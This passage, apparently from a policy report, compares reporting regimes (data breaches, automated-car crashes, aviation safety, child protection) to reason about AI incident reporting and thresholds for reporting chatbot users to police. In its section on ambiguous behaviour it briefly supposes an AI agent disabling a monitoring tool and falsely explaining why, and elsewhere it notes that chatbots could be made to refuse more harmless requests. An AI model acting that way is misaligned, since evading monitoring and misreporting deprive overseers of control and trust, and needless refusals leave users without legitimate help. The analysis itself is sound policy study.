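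Some of these reports were needless. Dipple-Johnstone (2018), then the ICO's deputy commissioner, said in the speech *CBI Cyber Security* that the ICO's breach line was getting about 500 calls a week. In roughly a third of them, the caller decided after talking to an officer that the breach didn't meet the reporting threshold. He said some organisations were "over-reporting" to be transparent, to manage what they saw as a risk, or because they thought they had to report everything. Others called within the deadline but knew very little, or didn't have their lawyers' permission to say more.

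This looks like defensive reporting, though organisations were also learning a new rule. A year later, Dipple-Johnstone warned in *Le point de vue de James Dipple-Johnstone* (2019) that "over-notification could attract unnecessary and unwanted attention". That warning gave organisations a reason not to report everything, and the laws on AI mostly don't provide one.

The ICO received 12,412 breach reports in 2024/25, fewer than in the GDPR's first year, but 17,431 in 2025/26, according to its *Performance overview*. The count includes only breaches that organisations noticed and chose to report, so it doesn't measure how many they kept quiet.

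Organisations usually face few consequences for reporting a breach, which helps to explain why they report trivial ones. In 2025/26 the ICO formally investigated only 2% of breach reports and closed 91% with informal action such as advice, according to Stephenson Harwood's *The ICO at a turning point*. Even so, the ICO has struggled to keep up. At one point 25.3% of its breach reports were more than a year old, against a target of under 1%, according to Decision Marketing's *Complaints to the ICO soar as performance takes a hit*.

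In November 2025 the European Commission proposed that organisations should report fewer breaches to regulators. They must now report a breach "unless" it is "unlikely to result in a risk". Under the proposal, they would report only a breach that is "likely to result in a high risk", according to LexBlog (2025). The change would matter most when nobody can tell how dangerous a breach is. Organisations must now report such a breach, but under the proposal they would not have to.

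The Commission would also extend the deadline to 96 hours. A lawyer at White & Case (2026) expected this to make little difference, because companies will still know little when they send their first report. The EU's data protection authorities supported both changes in February 2026, according to the slides *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026) shows that national governments were still working on a compromise text in May. The proposal was not yet law on 20 August 2026, according to Bright Defense's *EU Digital Omnibus Seeks 96-Hour GDPR Breach Deadline* (2026). The proposal would not change the rules in the United Kingdom, which has left the EU.

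### Crashes of automated cars

Since 2021, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies to report certain crashes that happen while an automated driving system is on or within 30 seconds after it was on. The requirement covers self-driving cars and driver assistance that a person must supervise, such as Tesla's Autopilot.

The first versions of the order produced many reports that NHTSA didn't need. If one company built the car, another wrote the driving software and a third ran the fleet, all three might report the same crash. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* describes these duplicates as having "little investigative value" and sometimes causing confusion. Companies also had to keep staff available at weekends to meet a one-day deadline, although NHTSA often didn't follow up for several days. NHTSA relaxed the order in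 June 2025.

| | Before June 2025 | Since June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes with a death, a hospital visit or an injured pedestrian | Report within one day and update it within ten | Report within five days and update it if key facts change |
| Minor crashes of self-driving cars | Report all of them monthly | Report monthly if damage probably exceeds $1,000, no other vehicle was involved or the car struck something |
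| Several companies connected to one crash | Each reports | Usually one reports |
| A month with no crashes | Report that there were none | No report |
| Estimated work for all companies | 31,319 hours a year | 19,208 hours a year |

NHTSA now expects 9,574 reports a year, including updates, and estimates that each takes a company about two hours.

The reports have been useful despite the duplicates. When NHTSA investigated Autopilot, it examined 510 incidents gathered through the order between August 2022 and August 2023. It set aside 197 (39%) because the evidence was unclear, another driver was at fault, or the crash had nothing to do with Autopilot or happened when it wasn't fully on (NHTSA, *Additional Information Regarding EA22002*, 2024). The other crashes, along with older ones, helped to show that Autopilot did too little to keep drivers attentive, and Tesla issued a recall in December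 2023. The order's fairly clear trigger, a crash with the system switched on, probably kept the share of irrelevant reports down.

The number of crashes that companies fail to report is less clear. Tesla's cars mostly alert the company only when a crash sets off an airbag or a similar device, and only 18% of crashes that police record set off an airbag. NHTSA found Autopilot crashes that Tesla's data link had missed. The Office of Senator Markey argues in a letter that underreporting may be worst for the most serious crashes, because they can destroy the equipment that sends the alert.

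Other carmakers may miss even more crashes, because many have weaker data links than Tesla and learn of a crash only if the customer complains. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that a manufacturer with good data may report more crashes simply because it learns of more. Companies don't have to report how many miles their cars have driven, so the public can't calculate crash rates from the reports.

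Tesla did not report a fatal November 2023 crash until June 2024, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). NHTSA concluded that limits in how Tesla recorded and labelled its data could have led it to under-report crashes of this kind. In 2025 the agency opened an audit of Tesla reports filed "several months or more" after the crashes. Tesla blamed a data collection fault that it said it had fixed, according to Claims Journal (2025). The fault may have been unintentional, but a company that is harmed by each report has little reason to look hard for such faults.

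A company can also report an incident on time but leave out the most serious fact. On 2 October 2023, a driverless car belonging to the San Francisco company Cruise ran over a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path. The car stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her more than 20 feet. Cruise reported the crash the next day without mentioning the dragging, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. It gave NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, a video of the dragging that same day, but did not correct the written report, even in its ten-day update.

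Cruise later accepted a $500,000 criminal fine under an agreement to defer prosecution. The fine was small for a company of its size, but California had suspended Cruise's driverless permits within weeks of the crash, partly because officials said the company had misrepresented what happened. Anyone judging compliance by the number of reports filed would have concluded that Cruise had complied fully and promptly.

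### Confidential reports in aviation

American pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can report safety problems to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates flying, asked NASA to receive the reports because it knew people would be reluctant to trust an agency that could punish them (AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*).

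Reporting to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System is voluntary, and NASA removes identifying details from reports before publishing them. The FAA can't use the reports to punish the people who filed them, unless they concern accidents or crimes. A pilot who breaks a rule by mistake can usually avoid a fine or suspension by reporting it to NASA within ten days, if the FAA has not found them in violation in the previous five years. The FAA can still record the violation. Pilots who fear trouble therefore have a selfish reason to report, while the same fear gives AI companies a reason to keep quiet.

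The system received about 400 reports a month at first and 8,841 a month in 2023, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, and has now received more than 2.3 million in total (NASA's *CALLBACK*). NASA expected to issue about 243 safety alerts in 2023, according to General Aviation News' *More than 100,000 NASA reports expected to be filed in 2023* (2023). That is roughly one alert for every 440 reports. Reports that don't lead to an alert can still be useful, because researchers can search the database for patterns that no single report reveals.

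But the reports can't show how safe flying is. NASA doesn't verify them, according to its *ASRS Database Online*, and nobody knows what share of incidents people report. A change in the total could reflect a change in safety or in willingness to report. Reports to a smaller American scheme, run by the Air Charter Safety Foundation, fell from 210 in January 2025 to 146 in June. The foundation's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) suggests that winter weather, safer flying and less reporting could all have contributed to the difference.

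Aviation's success with incident reporting may not carry over to AI companies, because it depends on individuals rather than companies choosing to report. A mechanic can report a fault that an airline would rather keep quiet. The closest equivalent in AI would be a confidential channel for engineers, with protection from dismissal, rather than a form that the company's lawyers fill in.

### What AI companies have reported so far

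There appears to be no public count of incident reports under SB 53, the EU's code of practice or the AI Act. California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) receives the SB 53 reports, but its published *Reports to the Legislature* included nothing about them in August 2026. SB 53 requires the office to publish anonymised totals each year from January 2027.

A low first total would be hard to interpret. SB 53 covers only severe events, so a total of zero could mean either that none occurred or that developers had decided borderline cases didn't qualify.

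Reports from outsiders could help to check the companies' own reports, but they often don't reach the right people. For *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems that researchers and users can use to report flaws or incidents, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Many AI researchers didn't know these reporting systems existed, and a flaw that affected several developers might require a separate form for each. The forms ranged from 7 fields to 53. Most had a field for the model's name but not for details that a developer needs to fix the problem, such as the model's version or the app in which the user encountered the problem.

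Only three of the 12 systems allowed anonymous reports. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even when the same flaw could affect the competitors' models. They concluded that people don't report flaws, leave out critical information or send reports to the wrong place. This suggests that too few useful reports are getting through, though the study didn't count the flaws people found but never reported.

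FLARE-AI is a single form with six required questions that can send one report to many developers and databases. It could make hidden incidents more likely to come out, so companies would risk more by staying silent. But its designers have tested it only in sessions with security researchers, so they can't yet say whether people report more with it. It also doesn't format reports for regulators, so companies can't use it to meet their legal reporting duties.

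### Deaths, near misses and strange behaviour

For clear physical harms, companies will probably report most of the cases they know about. A death that relatives, police and journalists have already connected to an AI system is nearly impossible to hide, so failing to report it would only add a penalty. Few reports should be wrong about whether someone was hurt, but many may involve harm that the AI didn't cause, as with the 39% of Autopilot incidents that NHTSA set aside.

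The main gap in reporting will be harms that companies never hear about. A car can send an alert when its airbag goes off, but when a chatbot user stops writing, the company may not know whether they died, lost interest or switched to a competitor. Lawsuits and coroners' records could test this prediction, which would be wrong if they showed that companies had known about many deaths and not reported them, or if regulators found that most reported deaths had no real connection to AI.

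A near miss might be an AI agent deleting a hospital's records, which staff restore from a backup before anyone is hurt. Near misses are probably far more common than events that cause harm. According to NHTSA, Cruise identified 1,113 reports of conflicts between its cars and pedestrians, of which only five were collisions. That is about 220 near misses for each collision. If AI systems had a similar ratio, a reporting duty that covered near misses would produce many reports of events in which nobody was hurt.

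Companies will probably report few near misses under their own names to a regulator that can punish them. Outsiders rarely learn of a near miss, so a company that stays silent is unlikely to be caught. A confidential channel with limited immunity might bring in thousands of reports, as it did in aviation. Fear of punishment would not be the main obstacle to reporting if companies volunteered many near misses without such protection, or if a protected channel stayed nearly empty.

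The hardest cases involve ambiguous behaviour. An agent that disables a monitoring tool and then gives a false account of why may have been trying to avoid oversight, or it may have misread its instructions. SB 53 requires a report if a model's deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, but the developer decides whether it does. Each report must also give the reasons the incident qualifies, according to the text of the law on Counsel Stack, a legal database. Few lawyers would want a company to state in writing that its own product had made a catastrophe more likely.

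Such reports will probably be rare and come mostly from the developers that test and monitor their models most carefully. As with the carmakers, the company that reports the most may simply have the best data. Developers might be more open than this, since SB 53 keeps the reports out of public records and some developers already publish embarrassing test results when they release a model. There could also be an early rush of cautious reports, as there was with British data breaches. The prediction of few reports, mostly from careful developers, would be wrong if most large developers reported such behaviour at similar rates, or if California complained that most reports fell below the threshold.

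### Would companies change their classifiers?

A company often learns that its system has done something harmful by flagging a user, so a more sensitive classifier will reveal more incidents, just as a better data link reveals more incidents to a carmaker. A duty to report incidents doesn't directly set the threshold for flagging a user.

A duty to report incidents could lead companies to raise their classifiers' flagging thresholds, the opposite of what a duty to report misuse would do. Suppose a company handles 100 million conversations a month and flags 0.1% of them, or 100,000. If its lawyers want someone to spend ten minutes checking whether each flag is a reportable incident, the work will take about 100 full-time staff. Raising the threshold to flag a tenth as many conversations would cut that to about ten. It would also leave fewer unread flags, which are a legal risk because a court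 might decide that the company discovered an incident when its software logged it.

A company that feared incident reports might flag fewer conversations for review but have its chatbot refuse more requests, because a chatbot that refuses a dangerous request usually causes no incident. The chatbot would then refuse more harmless requests too, and the company would know less about the dangerous conversations that still took place.

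Current laws probably have little effect of this kind. SB 53's reporting threshold is so high that hardly any ordinary flags would approach it, and a company can screen for those few cases separately.

Laws that require companies to count their detections could matter more. *AI Chatbots* (2026), by JCOTS, a commission that advises Virginia's legislature on technology, suggests making chatbot companies report "adverse incidents" to two state health agencies, including how many crisis referrals they made and under what conditions. The company's incident figures would then rise each time a classifier sent a user to a helpline. California will also collect yearly referral counts under SB 243 from July 2027, though it doesn't call them incidents.

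How people read those numbers would affect how many users a company refers. If journalists treated a high count as proof of a dangerous chatbot, the company could improve its figures by raising the threshold for referral, and would then miss some people who were suicidal. It would have a reason to refer more people who were fine if regulators treated a low count as neglect. Researchers could check for either effect by running the same test conversations on each chatbot before and after July 2027, which would separate a change in the threshold from a change in how many users were in trouble.

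## Which rules limit false alarms without losing true cases?

The Australian state of New South Wales raised its legal threshold for reporting suspected child abuse in 2010. By 2011/12, the number of children reported had fallen by 44%, while the number of confirmed cases had risen slightly. This is the closest any reform has come to an experiment in cutting false alarms, but the state changed several rules at once, and its child protection agency is now no less overloaded than before.

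### A higher threshold in New South Wales

Before the reform, reports grew much faster than confirmed cases. Between 2002/03 and 2008/09, the number of children reported each year rose by 68%, while the number with a substantiated report rose by 22%, according to figures in the Productivity Commission's *Errata — Report on Government Services 2013* (2013). An inquiry led by the judge James Wood concluded in 2008 that the agency was spending too much effort on less serious reports. Wood recommended raising the threshold for mandatory reporting from "risk of harm" to "risk of significant harm".

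The new threshold took effect on 24 January 2010. The state also abolished criminal penalties for failing to report, according to a factsheet from the NSW Department of Family and Community Services. Health, police and education departments set up Child Wellbeing Units, which advise their staff on whether to report a child and how else to help. Reporters got a decision guide, and new Family Referral Services could put families in touch with local help such as housing or drug counselling. The duty became wider in two respects, since it now covered parents who fail to arrange schooling and smaller harms that build up over time.

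The Productivity Commission's figures show what happened next. The percentages are calculated from them.

| | 2008/09 | 2010/11 | 2011/12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children reported | 110,339 | 61,132 | 61,308 |
| Children investigated | 62,095 | 34,138 | 31,110 |
| Children with a substantiated report | 13,957 | 11,536 | 14,667 |
| Substantiated share of children reported | 13% | 19% | 24% |
| Substantiated share of children investigated | 22% | 34% | 47% |

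In the reform's first full year, people reported 49,207 fewer children than in 2008/09, and the agency substantiated reports for 2,421 fewer. If the reform caused both changes, about one in 20 of the children who went unreported would have had a substantiated report. By the threshold rule, not reporting these children was right only if missing a child whose report would have been substantiated does less than about 19 times as much harm as reporting a family needlessly. A year later, the agency was substantiating reports for more children than before the reform, although the number of children reported had hardly risen. Either reporters had become better at choosing whom to report, or the agency was finding more in the cases it investigated.

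Other states give a rough idea of what might have happened without the reform. According to the Productivity Commission, the number of children with a substantiated report rose by 5% in New South Wales, 6% in Queensland and 43% in Victoria between 2008/09 and 2011/12. New South Wales missed almost no children if its number would otherwise have grown at Queensland's rate, but about 5,000 in 2011/12 alone if it would have grown at Victoria's.

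Child deaths are a poor test of whether the state missed more cases. The NSW Department of Family and Community Services' *Child Deaths 2011 Annual Report* (2012) counted 574 deaths of children in 2009, 589 in 2010 and 581 in 2011, but most children die of illness or accidents, so a rise in fatal abuse would hardly show in the total. Deaths of children already known to the agency fell from 139 in 2010 to 110 in 2011, but the agency also knew of fewer children, and the department gave that as the reason for the fall.

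The Newcastle Herald's *Competing priorities leave kids in lurch* reports that 16 of the 19 children who died from abuse or neglect in 2018 and 2019 came from families with a child protection history, and that 13 of those families had been the subject of a recent report that met the higher threshold. The numbers are small, but most of these children died after a warning had reached the agency, so a lower reporting threshold would probably not have saved them.

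### Why the agency stayed overloaded

Wood had hoped that fewer reports would leave caseworkers more time for the children most at risk. The NSW Ombudsman's *Keep Them Safe?* (2011) found that reports reaching local offices had fallen from 201,208 in 2006/07 to 95,491 in the first 11 months of the new system. But caseworkers assessed families face to face in only 21% of those reports, down from 23%. The share that offices closed because of "competing priorities" fell from 38% to 25%, while the share they closed after a few desk-based inquiries rose from 38% to 52%. By 2012/13 the face-to-face share had risen to 28%, according to the NSW Ombudsman's *Review of the NSW Child Protection System* (2014).

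That improvement did not last. In 2024/25 the agency received 244,710 reports that met the higher threshold, more than local offices had received under the lower threshold. The agency closed 65% of these higher-threshold reports because no caseworker was available, according to the NSW Ombudsman's *No capacity to allocate*.

Many people also went on reporting children who didn't meet the threshold. The state's official evaluation, *Keep Them Safe Outcomes Evaluation* (valentine, Cassells and colleagues, 2014), found that these low-risk reports increased substantially in the three years after the change. Some professionals reported a child even when the decision guide didn't require it, or reported the same child repeatedly in the hope of eventually meeting the threshold. Many were overworked or felt unable to help a difficult family themselves. Others were anxious and wanted a record that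 they had acted, in case the child later came to harm. This defensive reporting continued after the state abolished the criminal penalty for failing to report.

### Narrowing the trigger

A law can narrow a reporting duty by covering only more serious harms or by requiring more certainty. New South Wales limited its duty to more serious harms, and the threshold formula suggests why this loses less than requiring more certainty. Suppose a false alarm does 5 units of harm, a missed killing 100 and a missed minor assault 20. A warning about a killing is worth reporting if it has at least a 4.8% chance of being right, but one about a minor assault needs at least a 20% chance. Leaving out minor assaults therefore removes reports that would need strong evidence anyway.

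Requiring more certainty before a report removes some of the most valuable warnings, which concern grave harms that are unlikely but possible. For example, OpenAI's old test of an "imminent and credible" risk excluded the Tumbler Ridge attacker. A duty limited to killing and serious injury, with a fairly low bar for certainty, would probably limit false alarms while missing fewer true cases.

The main objection is that small signs can add up to a serious danger. New South Wales responded by adding cumulative harm to its list of grounds for reporting. An AI company can count repeated alarming conversations more easily than a teacher can remember repeated bruises, but it would have to keep intimate records for longer to do so.

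### Support instead of a report

Some recent American reforms try to reduce the number of reports by changing who must report or what else they can do. In 2021 Colorado's child protection ombudsman complained that mandatory reporters lacked the support they needed, and the legislature set up a task force the following year (Colorado Child Protection Ombudsman, 2025). A law signed on 31 May 2025 adopted the task force's recommendations that cost nothing, according to *HB 25-1188 Recap* (2025). Victims' advocates no longer have to report, which may make it easier for abused parents to confide in them. Other professionals no longer have to report what they learn outside work. The law also tightened the duty by setting a 24-hour deadline.

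The Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 25-1188* (2025) describes these modest changes as a first step. The aim was for the state to adopt the task force's recommendations "in whole". No results seem to be available yet.

Los Angeles County calls the current mandated reporting system "deeply misguided and flawed". People with a duty to report make 82% of the calls to its hotline, and the county says the vast majority of the allegations are never substantiated. It wants professionals to connect struggling families with help instead of assuming that a report is the only way to get it. The county hasn't published results showing whether families get more help or whether abuse goes unnoticed. New York's main change, in 2022, was to raise the standard of evidence for confirming a report, but it didn't change the duty to report.

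The best figures on support come from New South Wales, where valentine and colleagues estimated that each extra $100 per child spent on prevention and early help in a community was associated with 8.2 fewer reports of significant risk per 1,000 children. This is a correlation between spending and reports, so it can't show that fewer children suffered abuse. Few professionals used the referral services at first, and charities complained that they were getting more troubled families without more money.

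For an AI company, support would mean offering a user a crisis line or a conversation with a counsellor. Offering support by mistake does less harm than calling the police by mistake, so the company can reasonably do it on much weaker evidence. It does little to stop a user who is determined to hurt someone and doesn't want to talk.

### Protecting a reasonable decision not to report

A company will raise its threshold for reporting users if the law reduces what it pays for missed cases. In the earlier example, a company that pays in full for every missed case reports any user with more than a 0.5% chance of being a true case. If legal protection meant that it paid for only one miss in ten, its threshold would rise to 4.8%, the best level for society. With much stronger protection, the company would not report many users who were worth reporting.

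Evidence that such protection works is weak. New South Wales abolished its criminal penalty for failing to report and raised its reporting threshold at the same time, so nobody can separate the effects of the two changes. Clinicians in New York had legal protection whether or not they reported a dangerous patient, but still sent the state tens of thousands of names. People may report because they fear an inquest or press coverage more than a fine.

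Companies could also claim the protection without properly reviewing cases. To prevent this, a law could protect a decision only if a trained person had read the conversation, applied the company's published criteria and written down the reason. The protection should also cover decisions on which colleagues disagreed, so that the company has no reason to leave the disagreement out of the record.

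Colorado has a narrower form of protection that would suit AI companies. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *HB25-1188* (2025), a professional has met the duty to report once they receive the reference number of a related report already filed, so three teachers who know about the same bruise don't each have to call. AI companies that see the same public threat could share a reference number too, though a company with new information should still have to send it.

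### Making careless reports cost something

The law could instead make false alarms more expensive for the company. If the company paid a charge *k* for every report, reporting would be cheaper than silence when

*p* > (C_FA + *k*) / (C_FA + C_M)

If a false report costs the company 0.5 units and a missed case costs it 100, a charge of about 4.3 units per report would raise the probability at which it reports a case from 0.5% to 4.8%. The charge would apply to correct reports too, so nobody would have to decide which reports were false. The money could pay for people to read the reports.

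Fining companies for reports that turn out to be wrong would be much riskier. Most justified warnings about violence will not be followed by violence, and a company fined for each one would report only when it was nearly certain. It would be fairer to penalize faults the company could have avoided when it sent the report, such as forwarding a flag that nobody had read or leaving out a location it had.

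No major reporting regime seems to have tried either approach on a large scale. After complaints, Amazon introduced human review of its matches and xAI resubmitted its reports with more information, though neither faced a fine for false alarms. A regulator might achieve much of the same effect by returning bad reports and publishing the senders' names. Another drawback of the charge is that a small company could stop looking for dangerous users to avoid paying it.

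### Telling reporters what happened

Feedback improves the company's estimate of *p* without changing the costs in the formula. If police told the company that they had found no danger in any of 300 reports about one kind of role play, it could retrain its classifier or its reviewers. This would improve calibration in the strict sense and could reduce both false alarms and missed cases.

*Making a Child Protection report* says the New South Wales hotline tells professionals whether their report met the threshold. That doesn't show whether the child was in danger. valentine and colleagues found that the lack of feedback added to reporters' feeling that the agency had ignored them.

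Partial feedback can also mislead. If an overloaded agency closes a report without investigating, the reporter may conclude that the concern was baseless. The NSW Ombudsman described reporters who gave up after seeing no action, and a coroner heard that service providers were in effect being "educated" not to report. If an AI company trained its classifier on such outcomes, the classifier would learn not to flag the kinds of cases that police had been too busy to investigate.

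Police would therefore have to distinguish between people they found to be harmless, people they never located and reports they never followed up. They would also have to limit what they disclosed, because a company needs to know whether a type of warning was usually right, but not whether a particular customer is under investigation. Since the police hear only about users whom the company reported, it can't learn from their feedback which users it missed.

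### A screening body between companies and police

Diab considers a triage body that would receive companies' reports and decide which to pass on to the police. He objects, among other things, that it would still depend on companies constantly scanning private conversations.

A screening body changes both the number of reports that reach the police and the best threshold for companies. If a false alarm takes only a few minutes of an assessor's time and causes some loss of privacy, its harm might be 1 unit instead of 5, and society's best threshold for sending a report would fall from 4.8% to about 1%. Companies should then send more doubtful cases, but this is safe only if the assessors reject most of them. New York's counties would not have provided this protection, since they approved 98% of the reports on patients.

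The Child Wellbeing Units in New South Wales show how reporters may use such a body. According to valentine and colleagues, about a third of calls to the health unit and almost half of calls to the education unit were to put a concern on record or ask about the duty to report. Only 7% of calls to the health unit and 16% of calls to the education unit were to ask what services could help the family. The professionals' decision guide and the hotline's screening tool also used different criteria, so the hotline sometimes rejected reports from professionals who had followed the guide. The professionals found this frustrating, and some reported again.

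An AI screening body could avoid the second problem by applying the same written criteria as the companies. It would also need access to police records. Reports of an imminent killing should go to the police and the screening body at the same time, because a day in a queue could make them useless.

### Notice and appeal

If users learned about mistaken reports, they could complain, leave or tell a journalist, and the company would bear more of the loss from each mistake. If its loss from a false alarm rose from 0.5 to 2 units, its threshold for reporting would rise from 0.5% to about 2%. Appeals would also uncover mistakes. Anthropic reversed about one in ten of the bans that users challenged.

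Notice could warn a real attacker. To reduce that risk, a law could delay notice for, say, six months and let a court extend the delay while an investigation continued. This would protect most investigations, though some people would react badly to learning that they had been under suspicion.

An appeal can stop a mistaken report from causing further harm, though it can't undo a police visit. Google refused to restore the San Francisco father's account even after the police had cleared him. A useful right of appeal would require the company to reconsider the ban when police find no crime, and to correct the information it sent to the police.

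### Counting reports and checking their quality

The bill before Canada's House of Commons would make chatbot operators publish how often they notify the police. This would cost little and barely intrude on anyone's privacy. Outsiders could see if one company reports ten times as often as another, but they couldn't tell from these figures which company is making the mistake.

A published count can also distort decisions. New South Wales set its child protection agency a target for the number of children caseworkers saw. In the NSW Ombudsman's survey, nearly half of the staff who helped allocate cases said the target led some colleagues to choose cases that would improve the figures, such as large families, where caseworkers could see several children at once. An AI company judged by the number of its reports could similarly split one case into several or stop reporting hard ones.

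Case labels also need checking. The same agency often recorded "no capacity to allocate" as its reason for closing a report even when a caseworker had made inquiries and found little to worry about. In more than two-thirds of the closed cases the Ombudsman sampled, the record didn't show that anyone had decided the child was safe or that a visit was unnecessary. Managers therefore couldn't tell how many children they were neglecting. To check an AI company's labels, independent auditors would have to read a random sample of its cases, including some it decided not to report.

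### The figures an AI company would have to publish

An outsider needs to know how often the company is right about cases close to its threshold. Average precision isn't enough, because clear cases can raise the average even when many reports near the threshold are wrong. The company would have to publish the following figures at least once a year, separately for each kind of harm, such as violence or suicide.

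| Figure | Why an outsider needs it |
|---|---|
| Users screened, flagged, reviewed, banned and reported | To see at which stage numbers rise or fall |
| Outcome of every report: danger confirmed, no danger found, person not located, not investigated | To estimate precision without counting unknown cases as false alarms |
| Share of dangerous users among the weakest reports | To see whether the threshold is too low |
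| Share of dangerous users in a random sample of the strongest cases not reported | To see whether the threshold is too high |
| Known attackers who used the service, and what the company did about each | To count missed cases that came to light later |
| Dates of changes to the classifier, criteria or staffing | To separate a changed threshold from changed behaviour by users |
| Bans and reports that the company later corrected | To estimate the harm to innocent users |

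The following made-up figures show how the test would work for two companies. As before, a false alarm does 5 units of harm and a missed case 100, so a case is worth reporting if it has at least a 4.8% chance of being dangerous.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Users reported | 1,000 | 100 |
| Dangerous, among all reports | 68 (6.8%) | 60 (60%) |
| Dangerous, among the weakest reports | 8 of 800 (1%) | 20 of 50 (40%) |
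| Dangerous, in a sample of the strongest cases not reported | 1 of 400 (0.25%) | 32 of 400 (8%) |
| Threshold | Too low | Too high |

Company A reports too many users and Company B too few, even though both have average precision above 4.8%. Company A's 800 weakest reports include only eight dangerous users. Dropping those reports would add 800 units of harm to society from missed cases but prevent 3,960 units from false alarms. Company B has excellent precision because it reports so few people, but it fails to report users with an 8% chance of being dangerous.

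The samples have to be fairly large. With 400 cases, the margin of error around Company B's 8% is about 2.7 percentage points, so even the low end of the range is above 4.8%. With 50 cases, the margin would be more than seven points, too wide to show that Company B's rate is above 4.8%.

The hardest figure to get is the share of dangerous users among those the company didn't report, because nobody has investigated them. Auditors could have experts reread the conversations without knowing what the company decided, then check a year later whether any of the users had been charged with violence. But experts can misjudge a conversation as easily as the company's reviewers, and a user who was talked out of an attack won't appear in court records. A screening body could check a small random sample of these users against police files without contacting anyone, but this would mean searching the records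 of some harmless people.

People will also disagree about how much harm a mistake does. Someone who thinks a needless report does only 1 unit of harm would put the break-even point at about 1% and conclude that Company A's threshold is about right.
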